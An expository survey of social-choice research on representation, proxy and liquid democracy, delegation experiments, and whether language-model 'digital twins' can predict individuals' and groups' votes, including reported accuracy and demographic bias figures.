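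The lower limit is easiest to explain when the voters stand in a circle and the rule stays the same if everyone moves round by the same number of places. If a winning group is shifted k places, the shifted group must also win, and it must overlap with the original, or the two could force opposite results. So for every k from 0 to n − 1, the group contains two members who are k places apart (the same member twice when k = 0). A group of size s has s² ordered pairs, so s² must be at least n.

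These numbers describe the best-placed groups, and a minority would usually need luck or careful planning to be one of them. If all nine voters in the three counties voted by coin toss, the county result would differ from the majority's choice about 11% of the time. Small groups can also decide the result under majority rule. If everyone else in an electorate of n voters votes at random, a bloc of a few times √n voters can almost always do so.

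For almost all sizes of electorate, majority rule is the only neutral and positively responsive rule that treats every pair of voters alike. If the rule must treat every group of six alike, this is true for every size. A system of districts doesn't treat every pair alike, because only voters in the same county can carry it together. So it can be fair to each person separately while giving some combinations of people more power than others.

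### When the majority's candidate can't win

Even without districts, an election for a single office can also produce a representative who goes against the majority. Baldiga (2012), in *Representative Democracy and the Implementation of Majority-preferred Alternatives*, gives an example with 19,000 voters and five spending projects. Of these voters, 9,000 want every project. The other 10,000 dislike spending but each want one project, with 2,000 of them favouring each of the five. In separate votes, each project passes by 11,000 to 8,000. But a candidate who promises all five loses by 10,000 to 9,000 to one who promises none.

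Baldiga then asks whether this can happen when the choices are among ranked options. Each candidate in the model has a ranking of all the options and is bound by it once elected. Voters prefer the candidate whose ranking agrees with theirs on more pairs of options. To give representation its best chance, Baldiga considers only electorates whose majority preferences contain no cycles and so form a clear ranking. The majority candidate is the one who holds that ranking.

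With three options, the majority candidate beats every rival. With four, this can fail, as in the following electorate:

| Ranking | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 39.9% |
| b, d, a, c | 20% |
| a, d, c, b | 20% |
| c, d, a, b | 20.1% |

The majority ranking is a, b, c, d. But a rival candidate with the ranking d, a, c, b is closer than the majority candidate to the last two groups, and the two candidates are equally close to the second group. If the second group splits evenly, the rival wins narrowly, because the last two groups' 40.1% exceeds the first group's 39.9%.

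A candidate who loses to one rival can still win office, because that rival may lose to someone else. Baldiga therefore treats a candidate as unelectable only if some rival beats both them and everyone they beat. Under many majority-based procedures, including a simple model of two-party competition, such a candidate never wins. By this test, the majority candidate is always electable when there are up to four options, but may not be when there are ten or more. Baldiga does not settle the cases of five to nine options.

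The example with ten options turns the five spending projects into five contested pairs in a ranking. Voters are unanimous about the other 40 of the 45 pairs. Just under half of the voters side with the majority on all five contested pairs. The rest form five equal groups, each siding with the majority on only one pair, which is different for each group. A rival who takes the minority position on every contested pair differs from each of these groups on one pair, while the majority candidate differs on four, so the rival wins their votes and the election.

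No third candidate can both lose to the majority candidate and beat this rival. To beat the rival, a candidate must differ from at least one of the small groups on no more than one pair. Any two of these groups differ on only two pairs, so that candidate would differ from every small group on at most three pairs. The majority candidate differs from them on four pairs, so it would lose to that candidate.

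Baldiga shows that the majority candidate will not lose if the electorate has no second large group of like-minded voters. The exact condition is that, for any set of five or more pairs, fewer than half of the voters disagree with the majority on at least half of those pairs.

Electing the rival isn't obviously a failure, because more than half of the voters agree with the rival more often than with the majority candidate. Baldiga compares the result to vote trading, in which small groups each give up something to get a better package. The argument is weaker if voters care about some choices much more than others, because the model counts every pair equally.

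### Delegates on a line

Delegates do much better when the group is choosing a point on a scale. If each owner's delegate writes a budget within 1 of what the owner would have written, the median is also within 1 of what it would have been, because even raising or lowering every figure by 1 would move the median by only 1. With the three projects, by contrast, the group was wrong about all three even though no delegate was wrong about more than one.

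When many people share a few delegates, the delegates still reach a decision close to the one their principals would have reached. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) models a large population in which only a few members take part in person. Everyone else delegates to the participant whose position is nearest to their own, and the group adopts the weighted median of the participants' positions.

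Suppose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the three people who turn up want 1, 2 and 6. If only their own votes count, the median is 2. Now suppose everyone absent delegates to the attendee whose view is closest to theirs. The person at 1 then represents everyone below 1.5, or 15% of the population. The person at 2 represents the 25% between 1.5 and 4, and the person at 6 represents the remaining 60%. The weighted median is 6, much closer to the population's median of 5.

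Cohensius and colleagues proved that the winner is always the participant nearest to the population's median. Everyone at or above that median delegates to this participant or to someone higher up the scale, so at least half of all the votes go to this participant and those above. By the same reasoning, at least half go to this participant and those below. The weighted median must therefore be this participant's position.

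Delegation therefore never makes the result of median voting worse, because the unweighted median is also some participant's position, and no participant is nearer to the whole population's median than the one delegation selects. If n participants are a random sample, the average squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n without delegation and in proportion to 1/n² with it, at least when opinions are distributed symmetrically. Cohensius and colleagues conjecture that the 1/n² rate holds for other distributions too, and their simulations support this. With 100 participants and opinions spread evenly from 0 to 10, the typical error is about 0.5 without delegation and less than 0.1 with it.

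The result also holds if participants stay at home whenever their presence would make no difference. With delegation, they drop out until only the participant nearest to the population's median is left, so the outcome doesn't change. Without delegation, and with ties going to the lower figure, they drop out until only the person with the lowest figure is left.

Taking the mean instead of the median gives a weaker guarantee. Delegation still helps on average when opinions are evenly spread, but it can hurt in particular cases. Suppose the population's opinions are evenly spread from 0 to 1, and two participants want 1/4 while one wants 1. Their unweighted mean is 1/2, the same as the population's. With delegation, the two at 1/4 together represent 5/8 of the population and the one at 1 represents 3/8, which moves the mean to 17/32.

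These results assume that people can tell which participant is nearest to them. Delegation also can't make up for a poor choice of participants. If everyone who turns up wants a budget above 8, it can at best pick the lowest of their figures.

### One delegate for a hundred questions

The same arrangement can concentrate power when the group faces many yes-or-no questions. Cohensius and colleagues suppose that each person has a fixed probability of disagreeing with the majority on each question. As the number of questions grows, the participant who disagrees with the majority least becomes the nearest one to almost everyone who usually agrees with it. That participant then holds most of the votes and decides every question.

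Cohensius and colleagues call this a "dictatorship of the best expert", though the expert may only be the most conventional person present. Delegation improves the decisions of a small group but makes those of a large group worse, because only one person's opinion counts. Suppose individual probabilities of disagreement are spread evenly between 0 and 2/3. With five participants, the dictator goes against the population's majority on about 11% of the questions, compared with 21% for a simple majority of the five. With 101 participants, the figures are about 0.7% for the dictator and well under 0.1% for a simple majority.

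### Choosing delegates before knowing the voters

An organisation might want to appoint a panel of delegates before it knows who will vote. *Representative Proxy Voting* (Anshelevich, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for options on a line from 0 to 1. It calls a panel *θ-representative* if, wherever a voter stands on the line, their favourite option is within θ of their nearest delegate's favourite.

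Spacing the delegates evenly doesn't always work. Suppose the only options are 0 and 1, and the delegates stand at 0, 0.5 and 1. Voters at 0.49 and 0.51 want opposite options but share the middle delegate, who must vote against one of them. To avoid this, the boundary between two delegates' supporters has to fall at 0.5.

A well-placed panel can be small, however many voters there are. If delegates can be placed anywhere, 3/2 × ⌈1/θ⌉ are always enough, and some sets of options require at least ⌈1/θ⌉. If delegates can be placed only where there are options, the worst case requires 2⌊1/θ⌋. Here ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For θ = 0.1, the worst case requires between 10 and 15 delegates if they can be placed anywhere, and 20 if they can be placed only where there are options.

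The guarantee for individuals also holds for the group. Under voting rules that choose whichever option beats all the others in pairwise votes, the delegates' decision is within θ of the one the voters would have made themselves. As with the five owners' budget, this is because the winning option on a line is the median voter's favourite.

### Delegates who misstate their positions

The three towns that shared a bus service had no reason to send extremists once they took the median. But each of their delegates had a fixed share of the vote, and delegates who compete for supporters can gain by misstating their positions.

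*Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line* (Bielous and Meir, 2023) gives an example with delegates at −1 and 1.5 and one other voter at 0. The voter picks the delegate at −1, who wins by two votes to one. If the delegate at 1.5 claims to stand at 0.9, the voter switches and the outcome becomes 0.9. The delegate who lied prefers this outcome to −1, and it is also closer to 0, the median of all three true positions.

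People who delegate have no reason to misrepresent their views if they prefer whichever outcome is nearer to them, because they can't do better than to follow the nearest delegate. But a delegate can gain by lying whenever there are delegates on both sides of the median and none exactly on it. A delegate on the losing side can then win by claiming to stand at the median.

When delegates keep revising their claims, each side has to move towards the middle to win back votes. Bielous and Meir proved that the outcome never ends up further from the true median than it was when everyone was honest, provided delegates tell the truth whenever no lie would serve them better. If positions are whole numbers and delegates never cross to the other side of the median, the outcome settles exactly there. On a continuous scale, it might never reach the median, because delegates could make smaller and smaller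 concessions while the outcome keeps jumping between points near −0.5 and 0.5.

All of this assumes that delegates know where the voters stand. A delegate who knows nothing about the voters can't tell whether a lie would help or backfire. Delegates with partial information, such as poll results, pose the greatest risk, because they can settle on an outcome that is worse than if nobody had delegated. Bielous and Meir found that these delegates still reach the median if they choose their claims to avoid regret.

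## Does passing votes to better-informed people improve decisions?

People often delegate because they think someone else knows more than they do. Researchers who ask whether this improves a group's decisions usually study the simplest case, in which there are two options, one is correct, and every voter wants the group to choose it.

If a question has no correct answer, nobody can be right about it more often than anyone else, and passing on a vote may only replace one person's preference with another's. Many political questions mix facts with preferences. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, give the example of a country choosing between two economic policies. Once the country has picked a measure of success, such as GDP in ten years, one policy is objectively better. But a voter who cares more about clean air than about GDP gains little from a delegate who forecasts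 GDP well.

### One expert among 101 voters

Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a correct answer, and each is independently right 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time, far more often than any one voter, as the Condorcet jury theorem predicts. Now suppose they all delegate to one person who is right 80% of the time. Each vote is now more likely to be right, but the group's accuracy falls to 80% because the group is wrong whenever the delegate is.

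A little delegation can still help. Suppose the expert is one of the 101 voters. If nobody delegates, the majority is again right about 98% of the time. If 2 people delegate to the expert, accuracy rises by a fraction of a percentage point. If 10 do, it falls to about 95%, and if 20 do, it falls to about 86%. Once 50 people delegate, the expert holds 51 votes and decides alone.

The best number is so low because the expert's vote should count for only a few ordinary votes. When voters make mistakes independently, the group decides most accurately if each vote is weighted in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right. By this formula, someone who is right 80% of the time should have about 3.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time.

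### Do no harm and positive gain

Kahng and colleagues asked whether any way of delegating is sure to do at least as well as direct voting. They call a rule for who delegates to whom a *delegation mechanism*. It may involve chance, and it can simply describe how people behave. The *gain* of a mechanism M is

gain(M, G) = P_M(G) − P_D(G)

Here G is a particular electorate, including who knows whom and how often each person is right. P_M(G) is the probability that the group decides correctly when people delegate according to M, and P_D(G) is the probability when they all vote directly. Kahng and colleagues set two requirements:

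- *Positive gain*: there is a fixed number γ > 0 such that, for every large enough number of voters, the gain is at least γ in some electorate of that size.
- *Do no harm*: for every ε > 0, the gain is at least −ε in every electorate with enough voters.

Both requirements are weak. "Positive gain" needs only one favourable case for each electorate size, so it rules out little besides never delegating. "Do no harm" permits losses in small groups, provided the worst possible loss shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

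### Why local knowledge is not enough

In the model, each voter knows some of the others and has a *competence*, the probability of voting correctly. Voters make their mistakes independently. They delegate only to acquaintances whose competence exceeds their own by a set margin, α, so delegations cannot form cycles.

A mechanism is *local* if each voter's choice depends only on whom they know and which of those people are sufficiently more competent. Voters don't know how many others are delegating to the same person. Kahng and colleagues proved that no local mechanism satisfies both positive gain and do no harm. This holds even though their model favours delegation by assuming that nobody picks a worse-informed delegate.

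In the simplest example, one voter is right 4/5 of the time, the rest are right 2/3 of the time, and that one voter is the only person the others know. As the electorate grows, direct voting becomes almost certain to reach the right decision, but if everyone delegates to the person they know, accuracy stays at 4/5. The proof shows that voters can't rule out this kind of loss through precautions such as never delegating to the only expert they know.

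The proof starts from positive gain, which requires the mechanism to beat direct voting in some cases. To do that, it must sometimes lead people to delegate. So for some numbers m and k, a voter who knows m people, k of them sufficiently more competent, delegates with some probability ρ > 0. One can then construct an electorate in which many voters are in this situation and all know the same k experts. About a fraction ρ of these voters delegate to the experts. The other voters have no connections, and their competence is chosen to make the vote close. Direct voting still almost always succeeds, but its margin is smaller than the number of votes the experts hold under delegation. If the experts are all wrong, the group is therefore wrong too. This happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the experts' competence, and that probability doesn't shrink as the electorate grows.

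Suppose 100,000 followers all know one expert. The expert is right 80% of the time and each follower 60%. Another 900,000 people know nobody and are right 49.5% of the time. Direct voting produces about 505,500 correct votes, so the majority is almost certainly right. If half the followers delegate, the expert holds about 50,000 votes and decides the result, so the group is right only 80% of the time.

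But if the 900,000 were right only 47% of the time, direct voting would almost always fail, and the same delegations would raise accuracy from nearly zero to 80%. The followers can't tell these two cases apart, because in both they know one expert and nothing about the other 900,000 people. A local rule must therefore prescribe the same choice for them in both cases.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the loss it proves can be small. For example, if all the voters in the construction know the same three experts, and each expert is right 80% of the time, all three are wrong only 0.8% of the time.

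A central authority can avoid the problem by limiting how many votes each delegate holds. Kahng and colleagues describe a procedure that finds the person whom the most voters would accept as a delegate, gives that person votes up to a cap, sets everyone involved aside, and repeats. This procedure satisfies both requirements if the cap keeps growing with the number of voters, n, but more slowly than √(log n), and if nobody's competence is too close to 0 or 1. For a million voters, √(log n) is only about 3.7.

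The condition on competence is necessary because even one delegation to a better-informed person can do harm. Suppose two of five voters are always right, one is always wrong, the fourth is right 1/3 of the time, and the fifth is right 2/3 of the time. Under direct voting, the group succeeds if either the fourth or the fifth voter is right, and the probability of this is 7/9. If the fourth voter delegates to the fifth, the group's probability of success falls to 2/3.

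### Delegating to someone less informed

Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, doubt that people would pass their votes to someone better informed. Someone who is right only 10% of the time is in effect 90% confident in the wrong answer, so a neighbour who is right 70% of the time looks badly misinformed to them. Caragiannis and Micha therefore consider voters who delegate only to someone who seems to confirm their own view. These voters look for someone more accurate than themselves if they are right more than half the time, and someone less accurate if they are right less than half the time.

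They compared local mechanisms with two simple alternatives, direct voting and having everyone who knows a particular "guru" delegate to that person. If the margin α is small, every local mechanism does almost 50 percentage points worse than the better alternative in at least one electorate. This happens because the guru's followers can't tell which alternative would work, a problem similar to the one in the example with 900,000 unconnected voters.

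Caragiannis and Micha also showed that a group can benefit when someone delegates to a less competent person. One of their examples has five voters, who could be the owners deciding whether the roof will last. Amara is always right, Chen is right 70% of the time, Dora 60%, and Bruno and Emil 50%.

| Delegations | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| Dora and Emil both delegate to Chen | 70% |
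| Dora delegates to Bruno, and Emil to Chen | 85% |

Since Amara is always right, the group needs two more correct votes. The last arrangement gives Bruno and Chen two votes each, so the group fails only if both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. This arrangement requires Dora to delegate to someone who is right less often than she is.

Delegation can make a group much more accurate, even when the delegate is slightly less competent than the people delegating. Suppose 100 of 201 voters are always wrong, another 100 are right 99% of the time, and the last voter, whom those 100 all know, is right 98% of the time. Under direct voting, the majority is right only if all 101 competent voters are right, which happens about 36% of the time. If the 100 delegate to the last voter, accuracy rises to 98%, because that voter then casts 101 of the 201 votes.

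Caragiannis and Micha proved that finding the best delegations is computationally hard in general, even for a planner who knows everyone's competence. Even estimating the best possible accuracy to within 1/16 is hard. They ask why voters acting separately should be expected to do any better. The problem is easier if people can split their votes. Zhang and Grossi (2021), in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, showed that one can then identify the arrangements that give the most accurate decisions.

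Butterworth and Booth reply in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2023) that people choose delegates they trust, and that trust can outweigh a hunch about the answer. On a hard mathematical question, a doctoral student who is usually wrong would still choose a mathematics professor over an undergraduate who is wrong more often. Many people also choose a delegate long before they know what the question will be, so they have no hunch to guide their choice. Butterworth and Booth suggest that about 90% of delegations would be standing delegations of this kind. They extrapolated this figure from the German Pirate Party, whose statistics did not separate standing delegations from those made for a particular vote.

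The argument about trust is convincing even without the figure. Butterworth and Booth are also right that delegations don't have to be optimal to be useful. Despite the hardness result, ordinary voters may easily find an arrangement that is good enough.

Butterworth and Booth's answer to the troublesome examples is weaker. They expect such patterns to be small, rare parts of a large network. They argue that if the system capped each delegate's votes and average competence were above one half, the jury theorem would ensure a correct result. But if the voters' average competence was already above one half, direct voting in a large electorate would succeed too, and delegation would save people time without making the decision more accurate. They also expect voters to learn which experts deserve their trust, but that requires finding out afterwards who was right, which is often impossible in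 politics.

### When delegation is safe in a large electorate

Kahng and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst possible electorate. Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, studied more typical ones. In their model, chance determines each voter's competence, and anyone may delegate to anyone. A voter with competence pᵢ delegates with probability q(pᵢ) and picks person j with probability proportional to φ(pᵢ, pⱼ). If delegations form a cycle, the model counts the votes caught in it as wrong.

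Berinsky and colleagues proved that delegation does no harm, with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows, if two conditions hold with a probability that also approaches 1:

- *Limited weight*: the largest number of votes that anyone holds grows more slowly than the electorate, so even the most popular delegate's share shrinks towards zero.
- *Higher competence*: delegation raises average competence by at least some fixed amount, when each casting voter counts in proportion to the votes they carry.

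Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021) gave the proof in an earlier version of the work, *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*. Suppose delegation raises average competence by at least four percentage points. Then either the average was 48% or less before, or it is now above 52%. In the first case, a large electorate voting directly would almost certainly be wrong, so delegation can hardly make the result worse. In the second case, the group almost certainly decides correctly after delegating, because nobody holds enough votes to change the result by voting wrongly. If delegation lifts the average from clearly below one half to clearly above it, the group's chance of deciding correctly rises from nearly 0 to nearly 100%.

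Delegation works even if voters cannot recognise experts, as long as people who know less are more willing to delegate. Suppose half of voters are right 40% of the time and delegate 80% of the time, while the other half are right 60% of the time and delegate 20% of the time, and everyone who delegates picks a person at random. Four-fifths of the casting voters then come from the more competent half, so average competence rises from 50% to 56%. Berinsky and colleagues proved that in a model of this kind, the largest number of votes anyone holds grows only as fast as the logarithm of the electorate's size.

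Delegation is also provably safe when voters choose at random among people more competent than themselves, and when they are only somewhat more likely to choose more competent people. Both results assume that every voter has the same chance of delegating and that this chance is less than 100%.

The guarantee depends on how people choose their delegates. When voters only lean towards competence, the model limits how many times more likely one person is to be chosen than another. This excludes a celebrity whom almost everyone names, the problem in the single-expert example, but real systems have sometimes had such celebrities. The theorem also describes only what happens as electorates grow without limit, so it has little bearing on a committee of five.

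### News that arrives after people delegate

The positive result also assumes that casting voters make their mistakes independently. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, August 2026) changes this assumption. In its model, people delegate first, and the casting voters then hear some public news before they vote. For instance, members of an online organisation might choose delegates before a security audit comes out. The news can make some voters more reliable and others less, so each voter has two competences, one for each possible piece of news.

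Suppose the audit is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. In a large electorate, 90% of voters ignore it and are right 55% of the time either way. The other 10% rely on it, and are right 95% of the time if it is accurate but only 20% if it is misleading. On average, they are right 57.5% of the time, so they look like the better delegates.

If everyone votes directly, about 59% of the votes are correct when the audit is accurate and 51.5% when it is misleading, so the majority is almost always right in both cases. If voters who ignore the audit delegate to voters who rely on it, the group is almost always right when the audit is accurate and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so its overall accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 50%.

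Delegation did serious harm here because a misleading audit caused most of the delegates to be wrong at the same time. This happened even though delegation met both of the conditions that made it safe when mistakes were independent. Votes were not too concentrated, since each delegate need hold only about ten, and average competence rose from 55.25% to 57.5%.

Delegating to people with lower average competence can also improve decisions. If 90% of voters relied on the audit, direct voting would fail whenever the audit was misleading. Those voters could raise accuracy from about 50% to nearly 100% by delegating to the 10% who ignore the audit, even though the 10% are less competent on average. Gilbert and colleagues proved that delegating by average competence can violate "do no harm", and that a beneficial rule may send votes to people with lower average competence.

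The most cautious of the stricter mechanisms proposed lets people delegate only to someone more competent than themselves by a set margin, whatever the news turns out to be. Under some extra conditions, it keeps the guarantees that hold when mistakes are independent, but it may allow very little delegation if the news reverses who is more reliable.

Another mechanism lets a voter choose a delegate who is more competent than the voter after one piece of news and not much less competent after the other. This gives people more choice, but it guarantees a correct majority only if separate safeguards limit how many votes each delegate holds. In a third mechanism, voters exchange information along the network over several rounds, and every delegated vote ends up with someone more competent than the original voter after either piece of news. If the number of people who know any one voter is limited,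 so is the number of votes anyone can hold.

Voters would still need to know who is more reliable after each kind of news. Gilbert and colleagues assume that an outside source, such as a reputation system, supplies these comparisons, but do not specify how it would obtain them.

### What people do with the option to delegate

In experiments, people have delegated far more than they should. But in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) proved that delegation can help in principle. In their model, everyone wants the correct decision and knows who the experts are. Non-experts have private information of varying reliability, and each delegated vote goes to an expert chosen at random. For any electorate with at least two non-experts, there is an equilibrium in which some people delegate and the group is right more often than if everyone voted. Letting people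 abstain does not always have this effect.

In the laboratory, Mooers and colleagues told participants how reliable their own information and the experts' was. Participants delegated two to three times as often as in the equilibrium in which delegation improves decisions. When they could abstain instead of delegating, they abstained about as often as they should have.

Groups that could delegate did worse than universal majority voting in three of four comparisons, but the differences were small and never statistically significant. Because most votes come out the same way under either rule, Mooers and colleagues simulated more than 100,000 repetitions using data from 240 group decisions. Universal voting was right more than two-thirds of the time when it led to a different decision than delegation, but only slightly more than one-third of the time when it led to a different decision than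 abstention.

A possible explanation is that participants compared only their own accuracy with the expert's. Someone who is right 55% of the time may think it is obviously sensible to delegate to an expert who is right 70% of the time. It would be if only the two of them were deciding, but in a larger group the participant also has to consider how many others will delegate, which the two accuracy rates don't show.

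Mooers and colleagues then ran an online experiment that didn't give participants exact probabilities. Participants watched moving dots for one second and judged whether the dots that moved together were going left or right. The experts were the 20% of participants with the best recent results. People still delegated much more often than they abstained. In every version, group decisions were most accurate with universal voting, slightly less accurate with abstention, and least accurate with delegation. The temptation to compare exact probabilities therefore can't be the whole explanation.

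Berinsky and colleagues found more encouraging behaviour in six experiments with 168 people in groups with existing social ties. For each topic, participants could answer a set of yes-or-no questions themselves or delegate the whole set to another member of their group. They saw the questions only if they chose to answer. Those who had delegated later answered the same questions, so the researchers could compare delegation with direct voting in the same group on the same task. The experiments produced more than 11,000 votes and 62 patterns of delegation.

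Less competent people were more likely to delegate, and more competent people were more likely to receive votes. This behaviour makes delegation safe in the large-electorate model, and Berinsky and colleagues conclude that it makes liquid democracy more likely overall to find the truth. But Mooers and colleagues point out that there is little data and that delegation did not produce significantly more correct answers than majority voting.

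The results of the two sets of experiments therefore conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Participants in the laboratory were also more likely to delegate when the expert had a bigger advantage, as they should have been, but they delegated too often overall. Neither team found a statistically significant difference in accuracy between the groups' actual decisions under delegation and under majority voting.

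The experiments also differed in how easy they made it to delegate well. Berinsky's participants could choose anyone in their group, so votes could spread among many people. In the laboratory, all delegated votes went to a few designated experts, so frequent delegation quickly gave those experts too much weight. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) also reports mixed results, with delegation helping on some datasets and doing harm on others.

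The experiments also differed in what participants gave up by delegating. Participants in the laboratory were given information, which went unused if they delegated. Berinsky's participants delegated without having seen the questions, as a busy voter might. Such a voter would have to study the question before having much information to contribute, and neither team measured the time that delegation saves. But the voter could also save that time by abstaining. Berinsky and colleagues did not test abstention, and it did better than delegation in both experiments by Mooers and colleagues.

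## Can an AI system know a person well enough to stand in for them?

A voter who has no time to study a question could let a language model that has learned their opinions vote for them, rather than abstain or hand the vote to a neighbour. Researchers call a model of one particular person a *digital twin*. Whether digital twins are good enough depends on whether they have to predict each person's choice, only the group's totals, or only the final decision. A model can do well at one of these and badly at another.

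### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose the estate's 100 households vote on a new gate, and 55 of them want it. Three models each predict every household's vote:

| Model | Yes voters it gets wrong | No voters it gets wrong | Individual accuracy | Predicted Yes votes | Predicted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 15 | 70% | 55 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 0 | 92% | 47 | No |
| C | 0 | 30 | 70% | 85 | Yes |

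Model A is wrong about 30 households but gets the total exactly right, because its errors cancel. Model B is wrong about only eight, but all eight errors go the same way and the gate loses. Model C overstates support by 30 votes and still reaches the right decision. In general, if a model mispredicts *a* Yes voters and *b* No voters in a group of *n*, its individual error rate is (a + b)/n, while its error in the Yes share is (b − a)/n.

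Predicting each person's vote as accurately as possible can make the predicted total less accurate. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) describes a group in which everyone has a 60% chance of voting Democratic, and 60% do. A model that gives each person their most likely vote predicts that everyone votes Democratic, which is correct for 60% of them. A model that drew each vote at random with the same 60% chance would get the total about right, but it would match only 52% of the people (0.6² + 0.4²).

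A pollster could use Model A. But if it cast real ballots, the 30 households whose votes it reversed would have reason to complain, much as Emil would have reason to complain about the delegate who voted No for him, even though the motion passed.

### Predicting choices between policies in Brazil

Elections make people choose between bundles of policies, which is how the five owners ended up with none of the three projects that most of them wanted. In 2018 César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which software agents would help citizens decide on policies one by one without having to study them all.

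*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis from October 2026, examines whether language models can predict people's choices between political proposals. The experiment first appeared in Gudiño-Rosero's 2024 paper with Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo, so the models are old: LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to choose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the choices of half the volunteers and had it predict those of the other half.

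LLaMA-2 correctly predicted 77% of the volunteers' choices between two proposals, and GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon about 70%, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers picked one of Lula's proposals over one not in his programme, every model predicted at least 80% of the choices correctly, compared with 71% for the rule. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the rule made no prediction, but the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

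So the models had learned something besides party loyalty, but not much about particular people. In this test a model had only a volunteer's demographic details and political orientation to work from, so two volunteers with the same profile would get the same predictions. The models may have learned which proposals are popular with nearly everyone, which would also explain their success within a single programme. The models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. Some predictions also changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

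The models were more useful for estimating the whole group's preferences. Gudiño-Rosero measured a proposal's popularity by its win rate, the share of its pairings it won. The win rates from a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the whole group's win rates. When the models added predictions for some of the other volunteers, the figure rose to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points. These results are a good reason to supplement a small survey with a model, but a weaker reason to let the model vote for anybody.

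### Accurate about people, wrong about groups

Errors in individual predictions cancel out in a total only if they go in opposite directions, and Qi and colleagues checked whether they do. They used survey data from nearly 11,000 people who had voted in the 2012, 2016 or 2020 US presidential election. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and had each model predict whether the person had voted for the Democrat or the Republican.

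Qi and colleagues scored the predictions in two ways. Individual accuracy is the share of people whose vote the model got right. A group's *misrepresentation error* is the gap between the Democratic share that the model predicted for the group and the share that its members reported. These are the results for Claude, with a minus sign where it predicted too few Democratic votes:

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
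|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| Size of error for all voters, in points | 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Error for men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Error for women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| Error for people with at most a high school education | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

For 2016, Claude exaggerated the difference between men and women about threefold, but its errors cancelled almost entirely, leaving the overall result within 0.1 points. Llama's errors for men and for less educated voters went in the same direction. Errors by race were less stable. Both models put Native American voters about 14 points too far towards the Democrats in 2020, but the survey included only 89 of them. For Black voters that year, both models were within a point.

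Asking the model again doesn't help, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters. When Qi and colleagues instructed Claude not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community, its largest racial error in 2020 rose from 12 points to 26.

Leaving out some personal information made Claude's estimates for groups of voters more accurate. Without gender, its largest error for either sex in 2020 fell from 10.7 points to 6.2. Without education, its largest error for any level of schooling fell from 10.9 points to 3.9. Its accuracy for individual voters hardly changed. Claude probably treats these labels as stereotypes. When given only a voter's gender, it predicted that all the men would vote for one candidate and all the women for the other. But leaving out race moved Claude's estimate for Black voters from within a point of the true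 figure to 18.5 points too low. For Llama, leaving out gender helped a little and leaving out education made no significant difference.

This correction is useful for polling, but it would be hard to use in place of a vote. Qi and colleagues could tell which details to remove because they already knew how people had voted. A detail that misleads a model about presidential candidates might be essential for predicting a person's view on another question, such as school funding.

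### How well people match themselves

Six facts about a person are not much to build a twin from, and some researchers have collected far more. To judge the results, they need to know how consistently people answer the same questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a common method that divides a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. A score of 1 means the model reproduces people's answers as accurately as they do themselves after two weeks.

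In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for money. The team has since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, which took the part of each participant and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model never saw the person's own answer to the question it was predicting.

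| Method of prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude with both | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The usual method divides a version's score by people's own consistency, which gives the best version 72.8/79.5, or about 0.92. Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 0.75 by this method, so it is fairer to say that the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that crude guess and people's own consistency.

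A score of 1 wouldn't mean perfect knowledge either. Suppose Amara answers Yes to a question 80% of the time, at random. Asked twice, she gives the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts Yes is right 80% of the time, so it scores about 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68), even though it never answers No and she does 20% of the time.

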